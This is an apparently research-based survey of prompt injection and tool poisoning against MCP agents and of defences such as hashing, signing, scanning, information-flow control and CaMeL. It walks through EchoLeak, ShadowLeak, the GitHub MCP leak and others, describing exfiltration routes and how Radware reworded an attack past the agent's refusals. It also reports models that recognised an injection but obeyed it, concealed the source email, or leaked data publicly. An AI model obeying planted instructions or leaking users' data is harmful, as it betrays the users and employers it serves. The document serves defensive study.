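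Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. By clients they mean finished products such as Claude Desktop and Cline, which MCP calls hosts. They tried four kinds of tool poisoning on seven products, six of which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the results varied by product. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions before use.

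This is compatible with the framework results, since a finished product can add approval dialogs and other safeguards that a framework leaves to the developer. But a test that holds the model almost constant can show only that the product matters, not that it matters more than the model. The model made a large difference in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, where attack success rates ranged from 0.4 per cent against Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent against Amazon Nova Pro.

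### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence is that reasoning raised the average success rate of attacks on four Qwen3 models from 15.0 to 44.5 per cent. The evidence on model size is weaker, because without reasoning the rate did not rise steadily from the smallest of the four models to the largest (14.0, 5.1, 23.7 and 17.2 per cent). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a much lower rate (34.3 per cent) than the less capable GPT-4o mini (61.8 per cent).

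The 2026 results show opposite trends at different companies:

| Comparison | Earlier or smaller model | Later or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by generation | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
| Mistral, by generation | Mistral Large 2: 21.6% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| Mistral, by size | Ministral 3 14B: 34.3% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |

Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main factor is how much each developer invests in alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended. This fits the pattern, but they didn't measure that investment. They also repeat the warning that better instruction-following may make models more susceptible, although the Anthropic results in the same paper show that it doesn't have to.

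Anthropic's newer models could recognise the planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, and the attack succeeded in only 8 of its 530 valid runs. But in 4 of the 10 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it wrote that the text was a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway.

Some of the other low rates are harder to trust. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9 per cent, but among the most resistant in the newer study, at 3.6 per cent. It also had the same rate in all nine of the similar set-ups. This may be because it hardly used its tools in the newer test. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack, so a model that was bad at using tools would look like one that resisted.

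Which models are most vulnerable also depends on the attack. Tool poisoning succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo only 14.9 per cent of the time in MCPTox, but it was the most vulnerable model in Li and colleagues' test of implicit poisoning.

### Limits of the low rates

The 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 comes from 2 successful attacks in 465 valid runs. The provider's content filter stopped another 68 runs before the model wrote anything, and the study counts those as errors. Stopping those runs was good for the user, but they do not show how the model would have behaved without the filter.

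The larger limitation is that newer models may have seen similar attacks in training, as Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge. Every model faced the same scenarios, and most of these extend published techniques. Each run also consisted of a single user request, so the study could not test attacks that build up over a conversation.

The low success rates also come from tests in which nobody adjusted an attack after it failed. Adaptive emails worked far better than fixed ones in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, and Hu and colleagues' purpose-written tool descriptions almost always worked on Claude Sonnet 4. The low rates are good evidence that the newest Claude models resist known attacks, but weak evidence about how well they resist attacks written for one particular target.

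### Hashes that detect changes

If the model might obey a poisoned description, the host can try to catch the description first. The simplest check is for changes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and altering even one character gives a different code. The host would use it like this:

1. When the user first approves a server, the host calculates and stores a hash of each tool's description and schema.
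2. Each time the host loads the tool list again, it recalculates the hashes.
3. If one differs, the host withholds the new description from the model until someone has reviewed it.

None of the 12 frameworks makes this check. It would add very little work, because they load the list at most once per session. The check would have caught the change in the fact-of-the-day tool before its new description could affect any WhatsApp messages.

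Comparing hashes reveals that a description has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. If the booking firm corrects a spelling mistake, the user gets the same warning as if it had added instructions to steal a contract, and users who see many harmless warnings may start approving them by habit. The check also fails if the description was poisoned from the start, because the host would store the hash of the poisoned text and find no change in later sessions. For that reason, it would have missed the addition tool. It would also have missed postmark-mcp, where the developer changed the code rather than the description.

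### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding digital signatures, because a hash doesn't show who wrote a description. The provider signs each tool definition with a private key that only it holds, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. The definition includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. Any change requires a new signed version, which the user must approve. If the text changes but the version number doesn't, the host treats this as tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again.

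The design works well against copied names. An outsider could still offer a tool that claims to come from the booking firm, but could not sign it with the firm's key. Bhatt and colleagues define tool poisoning as this kind of impersonation, so they describe signatures as a direct remedy for it. The term more often means hidden instructions, which signatures do much less to prevent. A signature proves that the booking firm wrote the description, but the firm could still sign a malicious one.

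It is also difficult to detect when a tool's behavior changes but its description doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a wallpaper tool gains approval and later starts uploading financial documents while keeping its old version number. ETDI lets the provider include a hash of the tool's programming interface, which would reveal changes to the interface, but the wallpaper tool could start uploading files without changing it. Preventing this would require enforcing the tool's declared permissions while it runs, and Bhatt and colleagues propose an additional policy engine that could refuse individual actions.

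They built a demonstration but report no tests against attacks. Adoption is also an obstacle, because tool providers would have to protect signing keys, hosts would have to verify signatures and manage approvals, and both would have to agree on whose keys to trust. The NSA's guidance on MCP recommends a similar measure, signing the messages between client and server and giving them expiry times. This would expose tampering in transit, but a malicious server could still sign its own messages.

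### Scanning for suspicious patterns

A host can also check the contents of a description. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flagged text that looked like an instruction (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

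| Rule | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

Only the first rule was useful, since it also caught both scenarios that the length rule flagged. The encoding rule failed because the attacks used a code it didn't look for.

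Some of the 25 scenarios that the scanner missed placed their instructions outside the description, for instance in a tool's results. Others phrased the instruction as a policy, wrote it in another language or hid it in invisible characters. The scanner also missed parameter binding, the class of attack that had worked most often.

Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend a newer one. Honest developers have good reason to write such descriptions, but so do attackers who want to redirect the agent. A stricter detector would not solve the problem, since the one Hu and colleagues tried also flagged most harmless descriptions.

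Even a false-alarm rate of 7.2 per cent is high if attacks are rare. Suppose a company scans 100,000 tool descriptions and 100 of them are malicious. If the scanner performs as it did in the test, it catches about 44 of the 100 and flags about 7,200 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

This also affects attempts to count malicious servers. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of them. Unless people checked those cases by hand, most of them could be honest servers with clumsy documentation.

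### Descriptions generated from code

Another approach is to discard the server's description and write a new one. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, do this from the tool's source code, on the principle that the code determines what the tool does, whatever its developer claims. Their system has three stages:

1. It finds the code that can run when an agent calls the tool and removes the rest.
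2. It deletes comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words, so that the developer cannot use them to influence the result. A language model then describes what the remaining code does.
3. It turns the claims in that description into small tasks, has an agent try them, and deletes any claim that proves false.

The third stage corrects the model's mistakes. In one case, the model wrote that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent entered a formula without one, the tool returned an error, and the system corrected the description.

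On 208 tasks with 52 real tools, an agent completed 84.1 per cent with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7 per cent with the generated ones. Replacing the descriptions therefore did not make the tools harder to use, probably because many of the originals were poor. Seven of the 52 tools had no parameter descriptions. Generating a new description with Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest commercial model tested, took about 26 seconds and cost just over one US cent.

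Ye and colleagues also tried the system on seven published attacks, including the fact-of-the-day tool. They read the new descriptions and found none of the malicious or misleading phrases. They did not run the attacks again, but an instruction that is no longer in the context cannot influence the model.

In a harder test, an attacker renamed a tool's functions and variables over 15 rounds, trying to make an agent choose the altered version over the original. If the names had no effect, the agent would choose the altered version about half the time. It did so in 44.7 to 67.4 per cent of cases, with no upward trend over the rounds. The highest figure suggests that some names may have had an effect. The test covered only the choice between tools, not data theft.

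The approach assumes that the source code is available, that it is not malicious, and that ordinary defences filter out any overt instructions to the model that remain in it. The first assumption excludes many servers. Ye and colleagues had to drop eight of the 20 servers they sampled at random because they were remote or required a paid account. The office assistant could not use the method on the booking firm's tool, because the firm runs it on its own computers. Even if the firm published its code, the employer could not easily confirm that the firm was running the same version.

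The second assumption excludes cases like postmark-mcp, which Ye and colleagues leave to malware scanners. The third is doubtful because such defences have performed poorly in other tests, though deleting the comments removes the most obvious place to put an instruction.

### Inspecting the model's decision

The last kind of check looks inside the model for the influence of a poisoned description. MindGuard, a detector that Shaikh and Montaruli discuss, uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the context contributes to the next piece of text. If a booking tool's description strongly influences a request to open the contract file, for example, that could be a warning sign. This might catch an attack whose wording looks innocent.

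Shaikh and Montaruli report a precision of 94 to 99 per cent for the detector MindGuard. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so it does not show how many attacks MindGuard misses. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company has if it runs an open model on its own machines but generally lacks if it uses a commercial model over the internet.

### Who should check the descriptions

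Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five disclosures. The organisations rejected all five. In the replies they quote, the organisations mostly argue that the checking should happen elsewhere.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's software kit | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls, because the attacker controls any notice that a tool has changed |
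| LangChain | Authenticity of server data | The library should pass on exactly what the server provides |
| LangChain | Skipped checks on the format of tool inputs | The library works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

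deepset also agreed to make this clearer in its documentation. Microsoft's reply concerns AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 framework in the tests.

There is a reasonable case for these replies. A library has no record of which servers its users trust, and blocking or editing suspicious descriptions would break some legitimate tools. Programmers already accept that installing a malicious software package can compromise their computer, and they don't usually expect the programming language to prevent it. A weak filter could also make users less careful.

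Shaikh and Montaruli reply that users often can't vet servers as the vendors assume, since they install them from public registries or shared configuration files. If the protocol, the software kit and the framework all leave vetting to someone else, only the model's own resistance remains. No model provider guarantees that resistance by contract, and an update could change it without notice. Shaikh and Montaruli call the result a "structural accountability vacuum".

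Their case is strongest for rug pulls. The reply about MCP's software kit is correct that a client should not rely on a notice from the attacker, but the client can calculate a hash from the list it receives without any notice. Reviewing tool calls is also a weak substitute in current products. Huang and colleagues found that users of Claude Desktop and Cline had to scroll sideways to see long arguments in full, much as Cursor users did in the WhatsApp case.

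The proposal for a label that separates plain descriptions from instructions is less convincing, because the server would presumably write the label too, and a malicious server could choose whichever label attracted less suspicion.

The US government has directed most of its advice at the organisations that build and deploy MCP systems. When the NSA (2026) announced its guidance on 20 May, it warned that the specification "requires careful and cautious implementation for security". Rug pulls are possible because, as the NSA describes in the guidance, a server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities or access to new data without the user being asked to consent again.

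The NSA advises organisations to prefer maintained MCP projects and to give new servers their strictest code review. It urges caution about letting agents discover tools automatically unless the organisation can verify where the tools come from. It also recommends logging every call with its exact arguments and keeping an inventory of the servers and versions in use. The agency considers security products designed for MCP promising but immature. It does not measure how well its recommendations work, and many of them are ordinary good practice for software.

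For private data, the NSA recommends running the server locally where possible. Several of the checks are then more useful, because the employer can review the code, generate a description from it and keep using the version it reviewed. With the booking firm's remote service, the employer can still store a hash of the description and ask the firm to sign it, but cannot see what the firm's software does with the arguments it receives.

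## The channels by which data leaves, and controls on them

The employer can at least see from a log of tool calls that the booking firm received something, but other transfers are harder to notice. An agent can send data out by opening a web address or by putting an image in its answer, and neither looks like sending a message.

| Channel | Who receives the data | What the user normally sees |
|---|---|---|
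| Tool arguments | The operator of the tool's server | An approval dialog, if the host shows one, often without the full arguments |
| Web address the agent opens | The owner of the website | Usually nothing |
| Image that loads automatically | The owner of the server that holds the image | A picture or a broken-image icon |
| Email or message | The addressee | A copy among the sent messages |
| Public post or code repository | Anyone | The post, if the user knows where to look |
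| Answer shown to other users | People who share the agent | Nothing |
| Logs and stored prompts | The model provider, the host's developer and anyone who gains access to their records | Nothing |

A web address can carry data because the whole address goes to the website, including any text after the site's name. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address on the attacker's site with a document's title added to it, the title appears in the attacker's log. Images can leak data the same way, because an application has to request an image's address to display the image. A link in an answer can also send data, but only if the user clicks it.

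This can happen without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT offers a car-search link that already includes the user's location, so the search company learns that the user lives in London when the user clicks it.

Logs and stored prompts can expose data long after a task ends. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. Anything an agent reads this way may also remain in the session's records.

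*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test in which the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing traceable web addresses and login credentials between July and November. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos found evidence that attackers had compromised some providers and that some companies running models for others had accessed customers' prompts without permission. The test shows that stored prompts do leak, but it doesn't measure how likely a leak is with any one provider.

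### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, made the attack work:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions that appear to be for the employee, so Microsoft's injection detector doesn't flag them.
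2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's address contains sensitive data from the context.
4. The employee's browser requests the image automatically through a Microsoft Teams service, which passes the request on to the attacker's server.

The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved, so how much data was at risk depended partly on what the employee had asked about.

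Two protections besides the detector failed. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but the Teams service was one of them.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Aim Labs built the attack of that name in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind and describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical. But EchoLeak was also a demonstration, and Willison lists similar exploits against real products going back to April 2023. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that earlier attacks required the user to direct the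 chatbot to malicious content or limited what the attacker could steal, while EchoLeak did neither.

It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* notes that companies can stop Copilot from using external emails. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added such options with its patches, which may explain the difference.

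### The GitHub case

Willison used GitHub's official MCP server as an example of a single tool that meets all three of his conditions for data theft. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the theft on a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers filed a public issue, normally used to report bugs, on the game's repository and put instructions for an agent in it.

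When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the planted one and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories and created a pull request in the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request named a private project and gave the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

Invariant Labs demonstrated this leak with test data and documented one successful run, without giving a success rate. Every tool worked as intended, so Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server. It recommended monitoring agents and limiting each session to one repository, and promoted its own products for both. The limit would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix between repositories.

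### ShadowLeak

ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends several minutes gathering information for a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a user who has given Deep Research access to Gmail and the web and asks it to research the day's emails. One email, sent by an attacker, contains hidden instructions. The agent finds an employee's name and address in another email, then opens a URL on the attacker's server that includes those details.

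The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it never passed through the user's computer or the employer's network. The employer could not block it with a web filter or find it in network records. The user saw no sign of it either.

Radware planted the personal data itself, so this was also a demonstration. The agent refused the first versions of the attack. Radware studied the refusals, changed the wording and disguised the data, and eventually reached a 100 per cent success rate. Radware's security advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025) adds that a simple version worked about half the time. Radware does not say how many runs either figure is based on. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

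### Cases from 2026

In the PixelLeak case, AI agents exposed real company data without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports on research by the security company Glow. Developers often attach screenshots to a proposed code change to show reviewers its effect. People can do this on GitHub's website, but agents use GitHub's command-line tool, which could not attach images in private repositories. Some agents therefore put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them from the private one.

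The screenshots were public and showed unreleased software, client information and financial data, though this does not prove that anyone misused them. GitHub could remove the cause by letting agents attach private images, but companies would still have to find the copies that are already public. In 93 per cent of cases, the images were in repositories under a developer's own username, so a company that checked only its official account would have missed them.

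OpenAI's research agents made a similar mistake. According to The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites.

Companies have also written instructions aimed at other people's agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud used prompts asking agents for local data and their operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, and promised in December to stop. Alibaba Cloud's promise confirms that it made the requests, but not that any agent handed over data.

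### Lists of allowed destinations

The simplest control is a list of websites and services an agent may contact. An employer's list would probably not have stopped any of the four main leaks. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service, ShadowLeak bypassed the employer's network, and the other two used GitHub, which a coding agent needs. A list enforced by OpenAI could have blocked ShadowLeak, but Radware found no such restriction on the addresses Deep Research could open.

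Such a list usually approves a whole service, including any accounts that outsiders may have there. Breached.company's *The lethal trifecta strikes* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on the user's computer. Cowork blocked most outside traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's own service. Instructions hidden in an uploaded document made Cowork send a confidential file to the attacker's account on that service. To prevent this, the control would have to check the receiving account as well as the service.

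Redirects cause a similar problem, because a link to an approved site may forward the agent somewhere else. OpenAI also says that a strict list would trigger frequent warnings, which could teach users to click through them.

### Checks on web addresses

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is already public. Its crawler, a program that scans the web as a search engine does, builds an index of addresses without access to users' conversations. If an address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. If not, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

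This works because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If an attacker gets an agent to create an address containing the user's salary, that address would not normally be in the index.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this system Safe Url. It can show the user what information an address would send, or block the request. OpenAI applies it to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited, and to page visits in its Atlas browser.

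OpenAI promises only that the system helps prevent unnoticed leaks through the web address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain malicious instructions, and the agent could still leak data by email or in a public post. The check also interrupts some harmless visits. For example, if a website's owner asks OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT requests confirmation for every link to that site.

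### Blocking images and filtering data

Turning off automatic image loading would have removed EchoLeak's main advantage, that it didn't need a click. But Aim Labs had already made a version that used an ordinary link, so an employee could still have leaked the data by clicking it. Blocking images would have done nothing against ShadowLeak, because the agent opened the attacker's address itself.

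Data-loss filters search outgoing traffic for confidential information. They work only if they can inspect the traffic and recognise the data. In ShadowLeak, an employer's filter could not inspect the request, and the agent had disguised the data. In PixelLeak, a filter that reads only text would have missed confidential figures inside a screenshot.

A company can also mark files as confidential in advance, so a filter doesn't have to recognise their contents. But if the model copies a sentence from a marked file into an email, the mark no longer protects that sentence unless the system tracks where it came from.

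### Lockdown Mode

A provider can also switch off the features that send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a setting that does this in February for its business, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to saved copies of web pages, disables Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and restricts images in answers. With these restrictions on, an attack like ShadowLeak would have no channel for sending data out, even if the model followed the instructions in the planted email.

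However, hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The setting does not affect memory or stop users from sharing conversations. It also leaves network access unchanged in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it would not stop Codex from posting screenshots publicly. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, and may be tempted to when it blocks something they need.

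Data can also leave through connected apps. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks both live access to outside services and changes to data in apps when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an employer, it does not automatically turn off every app, and administrators decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let an app create or change anything an attacker could see, such as a pull request in a public GitHub repository.

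OpenAI says Lockdown Mode should substantially reduce the risk of a data leak but does not guarantee to prevent one. It gives no test results showing how large the reduction is. OpenAI also said in February that most users did not need the setting, so the default protections matter more for the general public.

### What a user must see before approving an export

A host can also ask the user before data leaves. To judge the request, the user needs to know who will receive the data, exactly what data the agent will send, and where the instruction to send it came from. For the supplier's attack on the office assistant, a useful dialog would look quite different from a typical one:

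| Information | Typical dialog | Useful dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "Send this email?" | The supplier's address, marked as outside the company |
| Data | "1 attachment" | The contract thread: 62 messages, including internal comments on price |
| Source of the instruction | Not shown | "You asked to send the agenda. The supplier's email asked for the contract thread." |

Showing only the recipient would not help here, because the user did ask the assistant to email the supplier. In the GitHub case, showing the repository's name would have been enough only if the user remembered that it was public.

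Showing all the data is impractical when an attachment contains 62 messages, but a summary by the model could be unreliable because the model has read the attacker's text. Software outside the model could at least take the file's name, size and confidentiality mark directly from the tool call.

The source is the hardest part to establish. The host can list the outside content the model read before making the call, but it can't always determine which text influenced the decision. Asking the model is also unreliable. The EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot complied.

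Approval also covers only the actions for which the host shows a dialog. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser displayed Copilot's answer, so a dialog shown only before tool calls would not have stopped the leak.

### Approval fatigue

Users may stop reading approval dialogs if they see too many. At Li and Xu's figure of 5 to 20 tool calls per request, a user who makes 20 requests a day could face 100 to 400 dialogs. Invariant Labs reports that Claude Desktop asks about each call by default, but that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking what the agent does. It gives no figures for this.

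"Always Allow" also tends to permit more than the user intends. A user who permanently allows an agent to create pull requests may have one private project in mind, but the permission could also cover public repositories. Limiting the permission to one repository would reduce the number of dialogs without allowing the leak in the GitHub case.

Another option is to require confirmation only for risky actions. Salesforce did this after Capsule Security found that attackers could use public web forms to extract data from agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. According to Claw Times, Salesforce fixed the specific problem and made human confirmation the default when agents take actions by email. Microsoft had patched its flaw in January 2026, but Capsule found that the patch did not fully stop the leak.

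OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) lists the case as an incident in which someone exploited the flaws in practice. But part of that entry is AI-generated, and Capsule's research made the flaws public, so the case is weak evidence that criminals stole data.

### Predicting what users would share

Software could show fewer dialogs by predicting the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which data it could share in various situations. The participants often allowed too much or too little. But each person's choices were fairly consistent in similar situations and often resembled other people's, which made them possible to predict.

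Wu and colleagues built a system that predicts a person's decisions by combining two methods. A language model uses the person's earlier decisions as examples, while a second method looks for people who made similar choices. The system predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when it made only high-confidence predictions, and was 66.9 per cent for a new user with no earlier decisions.

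Whether 85.1 per cent is good enough depends on the type of mistake. Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8 per cent and a recall of 85.2 per cent. If both describe decisions to share data, and cover the same predictions as the accuracy figure, the three imply roughly these results for 1,000 decisions:

| User's choice | System shares | System withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share (696) | 593 | 103 |
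| Withhold (304) | 46 | 258 |

The system would therefore share about 15 per cent of the data that users wanted to withhold. If precision and recall instead describe decisions to withhold data, the figure is 14.8 per cent. Either rate is too high for medical records or passwords, but it might be acceptable for a preferred meeting time. A host could use predictions for less sensitive data and still ask the user about the rest.

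The study measured what people said they would do in imagined situations, so their choices in daily use could differ. Wu and colleagues told participants that tools might be malicious, but they did not test whether an attacker could mislead the predictor. If a user had always let HR services see their address, the system might approve a request like the one in ShadowLeak, where the attacker's server posed as an HR service.

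## Rules on data flow that do not depend on the model's judgement

A list of allowed destinations applies regardless of the model's judgement, so no wording in an email can make an agent send data to a destination that isn't on the list. But the list checks only where the data is going. Information-flow control uses fixed rules in ordinary code too, but they also check who may read the data and whether an outsider's text could have influenced the tool call.

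Designers of such systems assume that an attacker can mislead the model at any time. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that anything an agent can do for a user, it can also do because the model made a mistake or an attacker planted an instruction. Security then depends on what the software lets a hijacked agent do. Attackers have reworded their attacks to get past many defences that rely on a model or a detector to recognise them, but rewording does not affect a check that looks only at labels.

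### Labels and the export rule

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. The integrity label marks it as untrusted if an attacker could have written or altered it, and as trusted otherwise. When an agent merges two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

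```
readers(x + y)  =  readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
trusted(x + y)  =  trusted(x) and trusted(y)
```

The symbol ∩ means the people who are on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben. Software can't reliably trace which parts of the context shaped a model's output, so by default the output inherits the labels of everything in the context.

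In its strict form, the export rule for sending data *x* to a set of recipients *D* has two conditions:

```
allow if   D ⊆ readers(x)   and   trusted(call)
```

The agent may send an email only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents and the context in which the model decided to send it contains no untrusted text. The first condition can't stop a planted instruction from triggering an email, but it limits what the email can contain. The second stops outsiders from triggering the email but lets the user send confidential data on purpose.

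*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version for tools that send data, in which either condition is enough.

### The rule applied to the office assistant

Suppose the employer labels the data for the agenda task as follows, and that only colleagues wrote the contract thread:

| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
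| User's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Agenda | User, colleagues, supplier | Trusted |
| Contract thread | User, colleagues | Trusted |
| Supplier's email | User, supplier | Untrusted |

The user asks the assistant to send the supplier the agenda. The assistant finds the file and takes the supplier's address from the company's address book. Everything in the context is trusted and the supplier is allowed to read the agenda, so the software sends the email.

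On another day, the assistant looks for the address in the mailbox and reads the supplier's email, which contains the hidden instruction and makes the context untrusted. The model follows the instruction, loads the contract thread and tries to send it. The user is the only person on both the thread's and the email's lists of readers, so the supplier is not permitted to read the result. The call fails both conditions, and the contract stays inside the company even though the attack worked on the model.

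The rule can also block something the user wants. Suppose the supplier's email contains no attack and asks for the agenda, and the user tells the assistant to answer it. The supplier is allowed to read the agenda, but the strict rule blocks the reply because the assistant read untrusted text before deciding to send it, and the software can't distinguish an honest request from a planted one.

| What the assistant tries to send | Supplier may read it | Context is trusted | Strict rule | Looser rule |
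|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, at the user's request | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contract thread, after a hidden instruction | No | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| Agenda, in answer to the supplier's email | Yes | No | Blocked | Allowed |
| Contract thread, attached by mistake | No | Yes | Blocked | Allowed |

The looser rule permits the honest reply, but it also lets the assistant send the contract thread by mistake. It suits an employer worried only about attackers. Preventing accidental leaks requires the strict rule, or at least the condition on readers.

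### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps outside text away from the model that plans the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
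3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as an address.
4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value, which record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or refuses the call.

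For the agenda task, the program might look like this:

```
agenda  = find_file("agenda Thursday")
email   = latest_email("supplier")
address = ask_isolated_model("Find the supplier's address", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment=agenda)
```

The planning model finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the email, so an instruction in the email to send the contract thread can't add a line to the program. The supplier could still trick the isolated model into returning a different address. CaMeL's capabilities show that this address came from an untrusted email, so a policy can block its use.

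Separating the models is not enough without the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policies switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. Two other attacks succeeded when the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, because the planning model had written a program that could carry out any instruction in the file. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

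One drawback of writing the plan in advance is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's results before seeing them, so it needs to know their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, required adding this information to every tool description. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

Planning is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the program has to allow for many possible situations. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark.

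CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that lacks a required approval may run for a long time before it fails. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If it finds a path through the program that breaks a rule, it shows that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that cover a whole task, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

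### How well CaMeL works

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes CaMeL's published AgentDojo results for two models:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks completed | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Office tasks completed | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack tasks completed | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel tasks completed | 1.4% | 74.3% |
| Successful attacks | 0 of 963 | 1 of 963 |

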